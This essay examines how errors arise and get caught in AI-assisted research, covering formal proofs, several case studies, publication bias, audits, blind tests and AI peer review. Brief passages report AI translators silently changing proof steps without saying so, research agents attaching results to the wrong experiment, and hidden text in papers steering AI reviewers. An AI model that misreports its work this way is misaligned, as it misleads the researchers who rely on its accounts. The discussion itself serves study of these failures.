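Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes how computers can check older proofs. In 2013, Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. The argument grew to more than 500 pages, and a computer verified it in November 2026. While formalising the classification of simple groups, Axiom found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all of them minor and correctable. But the method is not foolproof. Meta's attempt in May to formalise 26 textbooks was full of errors.

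Checking a formal proof also does not show that the accompanying paper is correct. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, with its Lean version and found that the two arguments do not correspond. An AI system translating a proof only has to produce something the kernel accepts, so it can repair or replace a faulty step without reporting the change. The formal proof may then establish the theorem even though the published explanation is wrong. A mathematician who borrows the method described in the paper may therefore not be using the one that proved the theorem.

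### Knowing a result that nobody understands

In November 2026 mathematicians knew that the Riemann hypothesis was true, but nobody could explain the whole proof. The second draft of Rubinstein's guide to it, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), was 265 pages long and still relied on 13 hypotheses that it took from the Lean code without proving them.

Some would say that the field still knows the result. Hales values mathematics above all for its consistency and reliability, and a checked proof has both. Mathematicians had also relied for decades on the classification of simple groups, although its proof covers tens of thousands of pages and, according to *Quanta*, no one person fully understood it. They trusted that proof because many specialists each vouched for a part. The Riemann proof is in one way better supported, because anyone with a large enough computer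 can rerun the check.

The opposing view is that mathematicians want more from a proof than confirmation that it is correct. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, argues for keeping human understanding at the centre of mathematics, because people who understood the ideas in OpenAI's papers could use them to do new things. Heidari and Mohseni's argument that a community needs members who can diagnose failures also supports this view. If a formal statement were subtly wrong, someone who understood the proof would be much more likely to notice.

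The first view is right about whether the theorem is true. A mathematician can safely use the Riemann hypothesis in another proof without understanding why it holds. The second view is right that the field lacks the methods and explanations that usually make a proof worth more than its conclusion.

### What other sciences can borrow

Scientists in other fields can use proof checkers wherever a claim follows from definitions and assumptions.

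Computer code is the most obvious case. A researcher could prove that a program never uses test cases to fill in missing training values, which would rule out the kind of leak that inflated the civil war scores. The proof would not show whether an input is a legitimate predictor of war, because judging that takes knowledge of the subject. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* is about a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. Claude Code wrote both the compiler and the proofs that it works correctly. Levine (2026), who shared the paper's abstract with an online discussion group, found the paper interesting but doubted the claim that such proofs make testing unnecessary. Tests can reveal that a program does the wrong thing even though it meets its formal specification.

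A computer can also check derivations. A checker can confirm that a formula follows from the equations of fluid flow, but not that the equations describe a particular river. In statistics, it could confirm that the correction for a language model's labelling errors is right on average if people correctly label a random sample by hand, but not that the sample was random or the labels correct. Writing the theorem formally would at least force the researcher to state both assumptions.

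A proof checker cannot test a claim about a protein or a tumour, because such a claim depends on facts that do not follow from any definition. In the cancer microbiome study, even a version of Kraken with a machine-checked proof of correctness would have counted human DNA as bacteria, because the database was wrong.

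## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares the eight cases. "Unknown" marks a gap in the evidence.

| Case | Error | Why review missed it | How others reused it | Who found it | Time to discovery | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil war prediction | Data leakage | Only the code revealed it | Two later papers used the same filled-in dataset | Two computer scientists | About 3 to 7 years | Unknown |
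| Cancer microbiome | Human DNA counted as bacterial, then artificial values | The held-out test data had the same faults | More than a dozen studies used the counts | Another team, including developers of the software used | 3 years 7 months | *Nature* retracted the paper; few later studies changed |
| Enzyme functions | Wrong functions for *E. coli* proteins | Test labels came mostly from other programs | Unknown | A biologist who had studied one of the proteins | At most 2 years | None known |
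| Protein structures | Misplaced atoms, missed effects of mutations | Unknown | Databases, drug searches and other tools use the predictions | Researchers with experimental structures | At most 2 years after release | Unknown |
| Literature tools | References to papers that do not exist | Reviewers rarely look up every reference | One fake appeared in 16 papers, perhaps through copying | Librarians, readers and automated audits | Unknown | Publishers had not acted on over 98% of the papers in one audit |
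| Model labels | Mistakes more common in one group of texts | Checks were small or missing | Unknown | Researchers testing the method | Unknown | Unknown |
| Research agents | Real numbers attached to the wrong experiment | The paper omits the runs that would expose it | Agents built on their own false results | Evaluators with logs and code | Found during testing | Not applicable |
| Machine-checked proofs | Bugs that let a false proof through | Two checkers each had a bug | None known | Came to light through an AI-assisted false proof | Unknown | Developers wrote a fix within an hour of the report |

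The evidence for any pattern in who finds errors, or how long they last, comes mainly from the civil war, cancer, enzyme and reference cases, where errors reached published research. The labelling and agent errors come from tests that researchers set up to look for them, and nobody has traced a specific wrong conclusion to a predicted structure.

### Who found the errors

The people who found the errors differed in how closely they were connected to the research. Kapoor and Narayanan were computer scientists reading political science, while the biologist who recognised the enzyme error had worked on that gene. The cancer team had no part in the original study, but one of the team's laboratories had developed Kraken, which the study relied on.

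That team also knew that contamination could produce false findings. Gihawi and colleagues cite an earlier study that found sequences from the wrong species in more than 2 million GenBank entries. Other researchers had already overturned claims of a microbiome in the placenta and in blood, where microbial DNA is also scarce.

In all three cases, the people who found the errors had both the underlying material and specific knowledge of how it could mislead. Having only one was often not enough. Two published critiques of the 2016 civil war paper missed the leak. Steven Salzberg, the senior author of the cancer study's reanalysis, told the medical news site MDedge that reviewers could not have searched the study's main genome database for human DNA because it was never made public.

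Once the right people looked, they sometimes found the error quickly. Salzberg said his team saw huge mistakes "almost right away" after downloading the data, according to Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article* (2024). Much of the delay probably occurred because the right people hadn't looked sooner.

Fabricated references break this pattern, because finding one takes only a search engine.

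### Whether plausible errors lasted longer

Several errors survived because they looked reasonable. Many political scientists expected a complex model to score highly, and a fabricated reference often names a real researcher in the right field. By contrast, reports of ocean microbes in tumours exposed the cancer error, and a specialist could easily see that *E. coli* does not produce a substance it was predicted to make.

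But an implausible result can also last for years. The strange microbes were in the cancer classifiers from the start, and the paper still passed review and received hundreds of citations. To notice the problem, a reader would have had to know which of the 1,993 groups of microbes in the data did not belong. Whether a result looks plausible depends on what the reader knows, so errors are most likely to go unnoticed in work that crosses fields, where few readers know every part.

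### What happened to later studies

Corrections rarely reached the studies that had used the faulty output. In the cancer case, Hermida and colleagues retracted their study, but other authors kept their own conclusions without a new analysis. When researchers rechecked wrong enzyme labels in one database, nearly all were unchanged.

The dispute also continued after the retraction. In 2025 Austin and Korem defended the kind of normalised values that critics had attacked. In *Reply to Austin and Korem*, Salzberg (2025) answered that they were refuting a misstated version of the criticism.

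*Demography-dependent variability in the human tumor mycobiome* explains that the original team used some of the same methods in a later study of fungi in tumours, and argues that the team has since addressed the criticisms. Ge and colleagues identify a further study based on the fungal data. The 2024 retraction covers only the 2020 paper on microbes, so readers cannot use it to judge the two studies that rely on the fungal data.

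Machine-checked proofs are the main exception. After developers fix a checker, anyone can rerun it on every existing proof, and any proof that depended on the bug will fail. Most sciences have no list of which results depend on which, and no easy way to retest them all. This comparison slightly overstates the advantage of mathematics, however, because programmers can fix their own software in an hour, while a journal has to settle a dispute between two groups of scientists.

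### When negative results go unpublished

A false result does little harm if everyone ignores it. *A Social Psychological Model of Scientific Practices* argues that the most important step comes after publication, when a field accepts a finding as established. The old belief that stress causes ulcers is one of its examples.

Nissen, Magidson and colleagues (2016), in *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts*, model how a field can come to accept a false claim as fact. Researchers test a claim repeatedly, and each test gives either a positive result, which supports the claim, or a negative one. Readers see only the published results. They update their belief after each one by Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability given new evidence, without allowing for positive results being easier to publish. The field accepts the claim as fact if belief rises above a high threshold,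 such as 99.9%, and rejects it if belief falls below a matching low one, such as 0.1%.

Suppose the tests give a false positive 5% of the time and miss a true effect 40% of the time. A positive result is 0.60/0.05 = 12 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so it multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 12. A negative result multiplies those odds by 0.40/0.95, or about 0.42. It therefore takes about three negative results to offset one positive result (ln 12 / −ln 0.42 ≈ 2.9).

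If the claim is false, 100 tests will produce about 5 positive and 95 negative results. The table assumes that all the positive results are published.

| Share of negative results published | Negative results in print | Negative results per positive | Belief in the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95 | 19 | Falls |
| 20% | 19 | 3.8 | Falls |
| 10% | 9.5 | 1.9 | Rises |

In the last row, most of the published results are negative, yet readers become more confident in a false claim. Nissen and colleagues find that, with these error rates and a strict threshold, a false claim is likely to become accepted unless the publication rate for negative results is at least 20% of the rate for positive ones. They cite a review of antidepressant trials in which 37 of 38 positive trials were published as positive, but only 3 of 24 negative trials were published as negative. Five more negative trials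 were published with a positive interpretation.

Demanding more evidence does not necessarily help. If the average published result pushes belief the wrong way, a higher threshold only means that more such results accumulate before a false claim is accepted. In the model, true claims are almost always accepted, so the main danger is accepting false ones.

AI could worsen this problem by raising the rate of false positives while readers still assume it is 5%. In experiments by Baumann's team, 26% of the tests that should have shown no difference gave a significant one when GPT-4o labelled the texts. At that rate, 100 tests of a false claim would give 26 positive and 74 negative results, or about 2.8 negatives per positive. Readers' belief in the claim would rise slightly even if every result were published. This is only an illustration, because the team chose its own hypotheses, and repeated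 studies using the same model would tend to share errors.

The model only partly describes the eight cases, because it assumes that researchers keep testing a claim. The cancer studies mostly reused one set of counts. Databases copied enzyme labels without any test, a process that the percolation model describes better. Publication bias is most relevant to AI literature tools, which can summarise only published results.

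Nissen and colleagues also describe how a negative result becomes more surprising, and so easier to publish, as a claim becomes widely believed. In their model, this greatly reduces the number of false claims accepted. They limit their argument to modest facts that a field settles with one or two dozen studies. The argument does not apply to conclusions with vast support, such as the link between smoking and cancer.

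### Illusions of understanding and narrower questions

Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, explain the danger through the psychology of trust. Scientists depend on other people's knowledge and can mistake it for their own. In one experiment, people who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon reported understanding it better themselves, though they had learned nothing about how it worked. Messeri and Crockett expect AI to encourage three illusions:

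- **Explanatory depth.** Scientists believe they understand something more deeply than they do, for example because a model predicts it accurately.
- **Exploratory breadth.** They believe they are considering every testable hypothesis, but are considering only those that suit AI tools.
- **Objectivity.** They believe a tool has no point of view, or represents all points of view, when it reflects its training data and its developers.

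The last two illusions accompany what Messeri and Crockett call scientific monocultures. Just as a farm that grows one crop is efficient but vulnerable to disease, a science that relies on one kind of method may produce more papers but have fewer ways to notice a mistake. For example, when online studies became popular in social science, questionnaires displaced direct measures of behaviour because they were easier to put online.

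The best-known evidence of narrowing comes from Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*. They used a language model to find 310,957 papers that applied AI, among 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences. They placed the papers in a mathematical space where similar papers are close together, and measured how widely equal-sized samples were spread. The AI papers were spread 4.63% less widely than the others. The AI papers also led to 22% less engagement among the scientists who followed up on them. Data availability seemed to explain much of the narrowing, since AI is easiest to use where data are plentiful.

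Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026), in *When AI Meets Science*, studied about 227 million works and also found AI-based research concentrated in fewer topics.

Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, looked instead at whole fields, measuring how much the vocabulary of randomly paired papers differed in 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. Vocabulary diversity stayed flat in physics and mathematics. It fell in computer science, but the decline began long before language models became popular. Health and life sciences seemed to narrow sharply after 2022, but most of that narrowing disappeared when the team removed 105 standard phrases about matters such as licensing and authors' roles.

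These findings are compatible. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the papers in Hao and colleagues' study, so they could be narrower than other papers without noticeably narrowing the whole field. Reading the 4.63% as the amount by which science has shrunk is therefore misleading. Bekkerman's team used a measure on which two random papers nearly always score close to the maximum difference, so it could miss a modest change.

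Stronger AI might also reverse the effect. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes economic models in which moderately capable AI makes familiar topics easier to study, while very capable AI encourages scientists to explore new ones.

None of these studies measured whether scientists overestimated their understanding, or whether narrower fields made more errors. The idea that AI tools create illusions is plausible but has much less direct support than the idea that AI papers cluster. Messeri and Crockett concede that some of these illusions predate AI and that new tools have always tended to create monocultures. They argue that AI is worse because scientists may use it at every stage of research and treat it as a superhuman colleague.

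The Riemann proof is a counterexample. Nobody fully understood the result, but mathematicians said so openly, and people have an illusion of understanding only when they don't notice that they lack it.

### Shared models and lost independence

Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, argues that science corrects itself because the people who produce results and those who check them are largely independent. They use different equipment, have different training and tend to make different mistakes. If the same AI model proposes a hypothesis, analyses the data and reviews the paper, a bias at the first stage may never be checked independently. Repeating the study with that model would give "an echo" of the first result. A wrong result could then enter the next model's training data and shape its hypotheses too.

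A simple calculation shows why independence matters. Suppose each of two checks misses a share *m* of errors, and the correlation between their misses is *r*. The share that both miss is

*m*² + *rm*(1 − *m*).

| Correlation between misses | Errors that both checks miss, if each misses 10% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10% |

When the correlation between two checks is 1, the second adds nothing. Jeannot's essay has no data on the size of this correlation, though researchers can measure it by giving several AI judges the same errors to detect.

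Jeannot also overstates how independent human scientists are. Researchers in a field often learn the same methods, buy the same instruments and run the same software. A shared habit helped the civil war leak look normal, and shared databases spread wrong enzyme labels long before deep learning. Nissen and colleagues point out that faults in shared software can raise false-positive rates well above what scientists expect.

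Agreement between laboratories can mislead even without AI. Sepich-Poore and colleagues defended the cancer finding by citing a separate group of patients and numerous papers from independent laboratories. Such papers are strong support only if their data and methods are also independent. If a dozen teams downloaded the same microbial counts, an error in those counts could lead all of them to find the same false microbial signatures.

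Shared AI models could still make the problem worse, because one model could handle every stage of a study in thousands of laboratories at once, whereas human scientists usually share only some of their tools. In the documented cases, people found the errors by using something the original work lacked, such as a cleaner genome database or results from earlier experiments. Asking the same model to check its own work may add nothing new. A second AI system could help if it used different data or methods, but even independent checks can fail together, as the two proof checkers did.

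### The errors nobody has caught

Every error in the table is known because someone caught it, so the cases cannot show how many errors remain undetected. They would look the same whether scientists caught nearly every serious error or only a small fraction.

Selection also distorts the patterns among known errors. Suppose a field contains 1,000 errors, of which 100 look implausible. If researchers catch half of the implausible errors and 5% of the others, they will find 50 implausible errors and 45 plausible ones. More than half of the known errors will look implausible, although only a tenth of all errors do. Similarly, Kapoor and Narayanan could examine only studies with available code and data, so code was bound to play a large part in what they found.

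The discovery times are probably too short as well. Researchers took 20 years to trace the wrong yeast enzyme label through the literature, and a system released in 2021 hasn't existed long enough for anyone to find an error that old in its output.

Retractions have the same limitation. Castro-Torres and colleagues found that journals retracted AI-based papers more often than other papers in most fields, though not in computer science and some physical sciences. This may be because AI-based papers contain more serious errors, or because other scientists examine them more closely.

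Some studies avoid part of this problem by checking outputs whether or not they looked suspicious. The review of 453 enzyme predictions covered nearly all of the model's predictions for one organism, and the audit of software defect research sampled papers at random. Each gives an error rate for the group it examined, though the reviewers could count only the errors they recognised.

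## Which checks work, and what they cost

The errors in the civil war, cancer and enzyme research were found because someone with the right knowledge happened to look. Researchers have proposed several practices that would make checking depend less on luck.

| Practice | What it can catch | What it misses | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting forms | Steps that authors overlooked or left out | Wrong answers on the form | Authors' time | Some for fuller reporting, little for fewer errors |
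| Blind tests | Methods that do worse than their developers believe | Errors in particular later predictions | Organisers and a supply of new answers | Strong for protein structures |
| Random audits | A high overall error rate | A rare error that decides the conclusion | Expert time for each item | Follows from probability |
| Human review | Some errors visible in the text | Most errors, especially those in code or data | About two hours per reviewer | Controlled trials |
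| AI review | Many errors visible in the text | Missing information, errors that models share | Cents to $50 per paper, plus time to read the comments | Early benchmarks |
| Provenance records | Reuse of predicted or retracted inputs | Errors that nobody has found yet | Upkeep of data and code | Mostly indirect |

### Reporting forms

Kapoor and Narayanan proposed a form called the model info sheet after their civil war study. Authors who fill it in must explain why the test data played no part in preparing, training or choosing the model, why every input is legitimate, and why the test set represents the cases their claim is about. They can justify inputs in groups, so a model with hundreds of inputs does not need hundreds of explanations.

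Kapoor and Narayanan say that these sheets would have made the leak in each of the four civil war papers detectable. This is plausible, but they already knew what the errors were when they made that judgment. An author who sees nothing wrong with filling in missing values in the training and test data together could sincerely report that the two were separate, and the sheet would then give reviewers false confidence. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this risk, and add that subtle leaks may go undetected in fields where neither authors nor reviewers know much about machine learning.

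*REFORMS* (2023), by Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, later provided a broader checklist. Nineteen researchers from several fields agreed on 32 items in eight groups, from a study's goals to the limits of its findings. Several items cover faults that appeared in the civil war papers.

| What REFORMS asks for | What it might have exposed |
|---|---|
| The share of missing data for each outcome | A test on data with over 95% of the values missing |
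| Every change made to the raw data | Training and test data filled in together |
| A reason why each input is legitimate | Inputs that were proxies for war |
| Comparison with suitable simple methods | A comparison with a rule that always predicts peace |
| The uncertainty of each score | Rankings based on 11 to 29 outbreaks of war |

The checklist would have helped less with the cancer study. It might have drawn attention to the normalisation, but Poore and colleagues could not have reported the human DNA in their bacterial genomes because they did not know it was there. Kapoor and colleagues also expect the checklist to be less useful when a result is easy to verify directly, as when a laboratory can test the properties of a new drug.

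Most of the evidence for checklists concerns what authors report. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) cites a systematic review that linked checklists to better reporting in biomedicine. At NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference, about half of the papers submitted in 2018 came with the code and data needed to reproduce them. After the organisers introduced a checklist in 2019, the share rose above 75%, although other pressures to share code may have contributed. Reminding reviewers about a checklist seems to achieve much less. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* combined two trials, with 421 manuscripts, in which editors sent such reminders. The share of items that authors reported adequately rose by only two percentage points, which could easily be chance.

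A fully reported result can still be wrong. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) argues that a self-reported checklist "verifies intention, not execution", and that someone who made up their results could complete the REFORMS checklist as easily as anyone else. AI makes it even easier to produce a paper that looks complete. In *Coding-Free and Privacy-Preserving Agentic Framework for Data-Driven Clinical Research* (2026), three AI-written reports met an average of 96% of the items on a medical checklist according to a language model, but 82% according to a person.

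No trial appears to have compared error rates in papers with and without a model info sheet or REFORMS. *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, a 2024 post on Kapoor and Narayanan's blog AI Snake Oil, reports that researchers have used the pair's work on leakage to document tests free of leakage and to find leaks in published papers. That is evidence of use, and the forms take little enough effort to be worth using on that basis, but the post does not show how many errors they prevent.

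### Blind tests

In a blind test, the people whose method is being tested do not know the answers, so readers do not have to trust their account of how they kept the test data separate. CASP, the contest in which AlphaFold 2 made its name, has held such a test every two years since 1994. CASP (2026) and its call for targets describe how the 17th round worked:

1. Experimenters told the organisers about structures they were about to solve. They had to keep the results out of papers, preprints, conference materials and public databases until the prediction phase was over.
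2. The organisers released the amino acid sequences, and research groups submitted predicted structures.
3. Independent assessors compared the predictions with the experimental structures. Assessors could not compete in the part they judged, and competitors could not contact them directly.

Keeping the answers secret matters more now that AI models train on much of what is public. Ouyang's *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning* describes a recent benchmark that recreated early CASP rounds. General-purpose AI models beat the best automated methods of that time, but the answers have been public for years, so the models may have memorized them.

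Blind tests also show researchers which kinds of prediction to distrust. The organisers call immune complexes, such as an antibody attached to its target, a major area of failure for current deep learning methods. They also report that predictions of how small molecules bind to proteins are often less accurate than experiments. A laboratory therefore has good reason to test a predicted antibody complex before building on it.

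CASP tests prediction methods, not the predictions people later make with them. The 2024 round had just over 150 targets, while the AlphaFold Database holds about 214 million predictions. The organisers also look for hard targets, and their rule of thumb is that a protein AlphaFold 3 can already predict well probably does not belong in the contest. A method's CASP score may therefore understate its accuracy on ordinary proteins, and even an excellent score does not guarantee that any single prediction is correct.

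A high rank in a competition is weaker evidence of accuracy than a high score. In *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, Mao and Yang (2026) report for Xinhua, the Chinese news agency, that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin won several first places in the 2026 round of an international protein structure prediction competition. The team's system runs several prediction programs and selects the best result. Its ranking shows that it beat its competitors, but not how often its predictions were right.

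CASP is cheap for what it provides. The NIH grant record *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)* lists a $638,990 award for 2023. At that rate, a two-year round would cost about $1.3 million, or roughly $8,500 for each of 150 targets. This excludes the cost of the experiments, which laboratories carry out for their own purposes. Those laboratories supplied about 1,300 structures over the first 16 rounds.

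Other fields may find the arrangement hard to copy because they lack a steady supply of new answers to check predictions against. Political scientists could publish forecasts of civil war and wait, but civil wars begin so rarely that it might take many years to learn which of two good models is more accurate.

### Random audits and decisive items

A random audit measures the outputs that researchers actually use. Suppose a share *e* of them is wrong and someone checks *n* at random. The chance of finding no errors is (1 − *e*)^*n*. After *n* clean checks, the highest error rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

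(1 − *e*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *e* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

If an audit finds no errors in 300 checks, the upper limit on the error rate is about 1%. If it finds one error, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

The precision of an audit depends on the number of entries checked and hardly at all on the size of the dataset, so auditing a large database takes little more work than auditing a small one. In 2023 two papers in *Nature* announced more than 2.2 million new materials found with AI. According to AI Snake Oil, an examination of 250 of the compounds showed that the dataset was mostly junk. If those 250 were a random sample, the estimated share of bad compounds would have a margin of error of at most about six percentage points.

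The 3/*n* rule holds only if the checker recognises every error. If the checker notices only a third of them, the upper limit on the error rate is three times as high, so 300 apparently clean checks are compatible with an error rate of up to 3%.

A low error rate provides little assurance when the conclusion depends on a few items. If one decisive item among 10,000 is wrong, a random sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including it.

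| Random checks, all clean | Upper limit on the error rate | Chance of checking one decisive item in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 0.3% |
| 300 | 1% | 3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 30% |

Researchers should therefore also check the items their conclusions depend on most. They can find these by rerunning the analysis with one item or group left out at a time, or by looking at which inputs a model relies on most. In the cancer study, the shrimp virus was the most important input to one classifier for adrenal cancer. A random check of 100 of the 1,993 groups of microbes in the full data would have had about a 5% chance of including the virus, but anyone who looked up that classifier's top input would have seen it.

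Checking decisive items need not take much more time. A researcher with time for 300 checks could spend 50 on decisive items and 250 on a random sample. If the random checks found no errors, the upper limit on the error rate would still be only 1.2%. The random sample is still necessary because researchers may misjudge which items matter, and an assistant with a hidden aim might put its errors where it expected nobody to look. Researchers should also keep the two sets of results separate, because decisive items are not typical and would distort the estimated error rate. If the outputs are labels, the random sample can also supply the hand labels required for prediction-powered inference.

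### How many errors reviewers find

Peer reviewers miss most of the serious errors that researchers plant in papers to test them. For *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues sent three test papers, each with nine major errors, to 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29 to 33%. Gusev and Bernal Neira summarise several controlled trials and put the usual range at a quarter to a third.

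Training reviewers helps only a little. In the one trial of error detection that Cochrane reviewed, trained reviewers found an average of 3.25 of nine errors and untrained reviewers found 2.7. If two untrained reviewers missed errors independently, together they would find about half (1 − 0.7² = 51%). In practice they would probably find fewer, because some errors are easier to see than others.

Human review also takes a lot of time. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* reports that reviewers in a *BMJ* trial spent an average of 109 to 117 minutes on each manuscript. They found about 2.7 major errors per review, or one roughly every 40 minutes. These errors were all visible in the text, so the trials probably overstate how well reviewers would detect a leak that is visible only in the code.

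AI systems find more planted errors at a much lower price. Litvak's November 2026 benchmark, *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The models found nearly all the errors in a first version, so Litvak made the errors subtler, partly by deleting information whose absence a careful reviewer should notice. Eleven systems or settings then reviewed the papers.

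| System | Errors found, out of 100 | Comments on the ten papers | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | $0.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 | $0.18 |
| Refine.ink, a commercial reviewer | 57 | 305 | about $50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 | $0.03 |
| Reviewer3, a commercial reviewer | 30 | 125 | subscription |

Together, the systems found 93 errors. The seven that none of them found were all omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had deleted the preregistration details and a statement that the authors had reported every measure and exclusion. Without these, a reader cannot rule out that the authors reported only favourable results.

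Litvak did not test for false alarms. The best system made 441 comments that did not match a planted error. Some of these may have identified real faults in the original papers, but someone still has to read them all. At two minutes per comment, GPT-5.5's 51 comments on a typical paper would take about 100 minutes to read, nearly as long as a *BMJ* reviewer spent on a whole review. The reader's time would therefore cost far more than the 30 cents.

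The *BMJ* reviewers read different papers with different errors, so the benchmark does not directly compare AI with people. Planted errors may also differ from the ones authors make. But the result is not limited to the benchmark's ten psychology papers, since Litvak cites a similar test across eight subject areas in which the best set-up found 71.6% of the errors. The models in Litvak's benchmark date from June 2026 or earlier, so current ones may do better. Gusev and Bernal Neira warn that authors can influence an AI reviewer with text hidden in the paper.

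### What agreement between models is worth

In *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?*, Varga (2026) gave six language models a published paper on recognising gestures from drone video. The study recorded only six people and reported about 99% accuracy, but it had apparently put images of the same people in both the training and test sets, a flaw called data leakage. All six models identified the leakage from the paper alone. This is encouraging, but the prompt asked specifically about leakage, and Varga did not test whether the models would also report it in a sound paper.

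Agreement among six models is also worth less than it seems if they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose *n* judges are equally reliable, the variance of each judge's errors is σ², and the correlation between any two judges' errors is ρ. The variance of their average error is then

(σ²/*n*)(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

For *m* independent judges, the variance would be σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

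*m* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how many independent votes a panel of nine models from seven developers is worth. The models judged how 1,000 pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one contradicted the other, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. Nine votes with a correlation of ρ are worth 9 / (1 + 8ρ) independent votes. Kohli measured a correlation of 0.39 on this task, which makes the panel worth 2.18 votes. On another task, choosing the better of two answers, the panel was worth 2.0 votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44.

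Adding more models of the same kind would barely help. As *n* grows, *m* approaches 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.39 even a very large panel would be equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. The nine models were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 pairs and wrong on about 29 of those. Independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best single member.

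Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree, so the exact figures may not apply to checking a scientific paper, but other panels show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones. *SynthAVE* (2026) checked product data with 21 combinations of models and prompts, which were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation was 0.53 between models from the same family and 0.34 between families, so adding a model from another developer helps more than adding a new prompt for the same model.

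Litvak nevertheless describes the systems' errors as surprisingly uncorrelated, because pooling the systems' results raised the number of errors found from 71 to 93. The two findings are compatible because Litvak counted an error as found if any system mentioned it. Under that rule, a second system can add many finds even if it misses some of the same errors as the first. But all 11 systems together still missed seven of the 100 errors, all of the same type, and if their misses had been independent, they would have missed far fewer than one on average.

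Researchers can use several models to find possible errors, but should not treat agreement among all the models as proof. To confirm a result, they need an experiment, a random audit by people, a formal proof in mathematics, or other evidence that does not come from a similar model.

### Labels, logs and retraction alerts

A provenance label records whether someone measured a value, a model predicted it or a program copied it from another entry. It should also include the model's version and confidence score, and stay with the value when others reuse it. Programs that annotate proteins could then copy only from tested entries, so errors would not build up as a database grows. However, a label cannot show that researchers interpreted a measurement correctly. The function predicted for the protein YciO was wrong even though a laboratory test had appeared to support it.

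Code and data let other people look for errors that aren't visible in a paper, but only if authors provide them when they publish. Kapoor and colleagues cite a study of 1,792 papers whose authors had promised to share data on request, and 93% of them did not. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite another in which researchers requested the materials for 204 papers in *Science* and could reproduce the results of only 26%.

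Reproducing results can be difficult even when authors and editors are willing. Two editors of a special issue on predicting children's lives spent 13 months trying to reproduce the results of 12 papers and succeeded with seven.

Logs also help check work by AI agents. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe automated checkers that used logs to detect nearly all the failed runs researchers had planted. The checkers were worse at noticing when the paper and the code disagreed.

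Retraction alerts deal with errors that someone has already found. Samsonau's program, sciwrite-lint, compares each reference in a manuscript with Retraction Watch's database. It also looks at the reference lists of the cited papers, so it could warn that a cited study relied on a retracted paper even if the manuscript doesn't cite the retracted paper itself. The first run takes up to 30 minutes for a typical paper on a computer with one consumer graphics card, and the databases it uses are free.

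Readers badly need such alerts because they seldom learn of failures on their own. AI Snake Oil reports that after a study fails to replicate, only 3% of the articles that cite it also cite the failed attempt. But a program that follows references cannot distinguish studies that used a retracted paper's data from studies that only mentioned the paper as background, and it may miss studies that got the data through a website such as cBioPortal. Databases could solve both problems by giving each dataset a permanent identifier and recording which studies used it. Even then, alerts would start only after a retraction, which can take years.

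### Who pays for checking

The person who does the checking usually gets little of the benefit. Suppose a check takes an author two weeks and has a 10% chance of finding an error that would otherwise waste six months for each of 12 later teams. On average, the check saves those teams a total of 0.10 × 12 × 6 = 7.2 months of work, but the author does all the checking and may lose a publication if it finds an error.

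Authors who skip the check rarely suffer for it. Kapoor and Narayanan write on their blog that journals almost never retract faulty papers and that researchers gain little by exposing them. They have also heard from researchers who could not publish sound models because their scores were lower than the inflated ones already in print.

Journals have similar reasons to avoid such checks. Kapoor and colleagues cite a survey of 318 biomedical journals in which almost a third had no policy on sharing data. A widely used set of standards for open research has three levels, and only the highest requires the journal to confirm before publication that the code and data produce the reported results. A journal that does this publishes more slowly and may lose authors to less demanding competitors. But *Nature Methods* reviews code as well as text, and Litvak mentions that two leading economics societies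 have agreed to add Refine.ink's AI reviews to their journals' submission process.

AI could free some of the time needed for checking. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a survey by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech of 637 scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom. Of those who saved time by using AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking the AI's output. The rest may go into producing more papers, which then need reviewers.

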